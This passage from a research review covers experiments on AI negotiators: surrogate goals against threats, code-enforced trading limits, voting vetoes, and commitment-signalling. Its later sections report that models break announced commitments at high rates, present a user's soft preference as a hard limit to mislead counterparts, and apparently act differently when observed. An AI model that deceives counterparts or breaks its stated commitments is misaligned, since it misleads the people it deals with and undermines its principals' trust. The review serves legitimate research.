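- **Translation in separate steps.** One request asks a model whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, another request asks for a version with the corresponding real threat. A final request asks for a response to that version, without mentioning surrogate goals.
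- **Translation with fine-tuning.** This uses the same steps, but with a model that has had extra training in rewriting the threats.

Keeping the steps separate is meant to stop the model from reasoning, as Aliceland's commission might, that the stakes are unreal. In the translation methods, the text that the model finally responds to mentions only rumours. If the earlier steps work perfectly, that text describes a real threat, so the model has to respond as it would to any real threat.

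### How well the methods worked

The test used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered and corrected. Each had a real threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 responses to each threat.

The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, so they would have passed the test without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote a longer prompt to make the responses more varied and discourage giving in to pointless threats.

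For each scenario, the researchers estimated how much the chance of giving in to the surrogate threat differed from the original chance of giving in to the real one. They had to correct for sampling noise because, with 20 responses to each threat, even a model with a 50% chance of giving in to each would typically show a gap of about 16 percentage points.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, and translation in separate steps was nearly as close. Prompting alone did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own responses worked better than training it on GPT-4's. Translation worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

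A surrogate goal should also not change the rest of the model's behaviour. David wouldn't want his representative to spend his money campaigning against an art show where somebody burns banknotes. The researchers therefore tried 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the chance that the model would stop the burning.

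| Method | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Translation in separate steps | 1 to 5 |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the prompt | about 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | more than 10 |

Fine-tuning and translation had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend translation overall, because it leaves the model's response unchanged whenever the first step finds no surrogate threat.

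The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The ranking of the methods may have changed, because a newer model might follow the simple prompt more closely or be more likely to infer that burning money does David no harm.

The experiment also didn't test how ScamCo, the threatener, would choose between rumours and burning money, so the results don't show whether a real counterpart would switch to the harmless threat. To switch, the counterpart would have to trust that the representative really cared about both threats equally. The scenarios were also unusually simple. If David could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, for example, it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

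### Limits on AI negotiators

A principal using a software agent can either forbid an option or remove it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared several kinds of AI help in a trading game. It reports that people strongly preferred an advisor that left the decisions to them, but groups gained the most when AI representatives traded on their own. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting the representative trade freely within limits set by the user. Separate code would block any trade above a maximum size, and the user would have a short time to veto any other trade.

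A limit written only in the model's instructions forbids a trade, but the model might still make it by mistake or because the counterpart manipulates the model. Code that enforces the limit makes the trade impossible. To gain a bargaining advantage, the user would also have to show the counterpart that the code is there.

Two recent benchmarks test whether models obey prohibitions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gives a representative one limit on what it may accept alone and another on what it must ask its principal about. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens these limits partway through. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) records a critical violation if a negotiator offers or accepts a price worse than its limit. Researchers would need to compare bargains with and without a limit to find out whether it also gets the principal a better deal.

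Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, compares voting rules in this way. Ali had a language model act for three groups, with a separate representative for each, and told every representative to earn its group as much as it could. The representatives voted on a single offer, and each group got a fallback payoff if the offer failed. Requiring unanimity removes the option of imposing a deal on a group that votes no.

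In games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. So the veto protected each group but usually left them all with the fallback.

Another 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B suggest why good deals were rare. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about 30 times. The model did so only six times, even though it had seen all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so 31 times. The voters made no mistakes. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and on each of the 83 others, the representative of the group that would lose voted no.

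A veto is therefore like an SPI in that it stops a group from doing worse than its fallback, but somebody still has to propose the improvement.

### When a model says its offer is final

Training can make a model sound committed, even though the phrases it uses don't bind it to anything. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), researchers trained small language models to negotiate better results. The share of messages with phrases like "final offer" or "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% in a task based on Craigslist, a classified ads site, and from 2% to 43% in a job interview task. The models also conceded more slowly.

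Experiments outside bargaining give a counterpart reason to doubt a model's announced commitments. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke such commitments in repeated games with copies of themselves. In a game about sharing a common resource, the Llama model broke about 10% of its commitments and the GPT model broke 74%. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Llama broke 98% and Claude broke 27%. A model that keeps most of its commitments in one game may therefore break them in another. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the experimenters assigned the promises, and the models still broke them when they could gain by doing so.

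A representative can also mislead the counterpart about its own options. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) classifies how AI representatives behave, and one of its categories is for those that present a user's soft preference as a strict limit or a lack of authority. Sam would be doing this if he told the florist he wasn't allowed to go below $9,000 when Nora had said only that she hoped for that much.

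### Where behaviour matches the theory

People respond to a visible restriction broadly as Schelling expected, and hiding the restriction can remove its benefit or turn it into a loss. But people are less aggressive than the theory predicts. Responders in Jena could have taken nearly all the gains from a deal but settled for about half. This restraint seems to have helped both sides, because they reached more agreements than players in the ordinary game. People also need practice to see that giving up an option or information can help them, so a theory that assumes they see this at once will predict beginners' behavior poorly.

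There is much less evidence on SPIs. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on them, and their own test covers only how a representative responds to threats, not whether two principals would agree to an SPI or make higher demands because of it.

None of these experiments tests unawareness of one's own actions in bargaining. The players in Copenhagen who refused to look knew there was a demand, and the uninformed proposers in Cologne knew both possible results of the draw. Laboratory instructions usually describe every action, and participants often must pass a quiz on the instructions before they start.

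To test unawareness, an experimenter would have to hide an action from one player, tell the counterpart that it was hidden, and control whether the counterpart could mention it. Leaving the action out of a language model's prompt might not be enough. For example, a model told only to sell a van for $9,000 could still consider accepting less, because its training data includes many examples of sellers who did.
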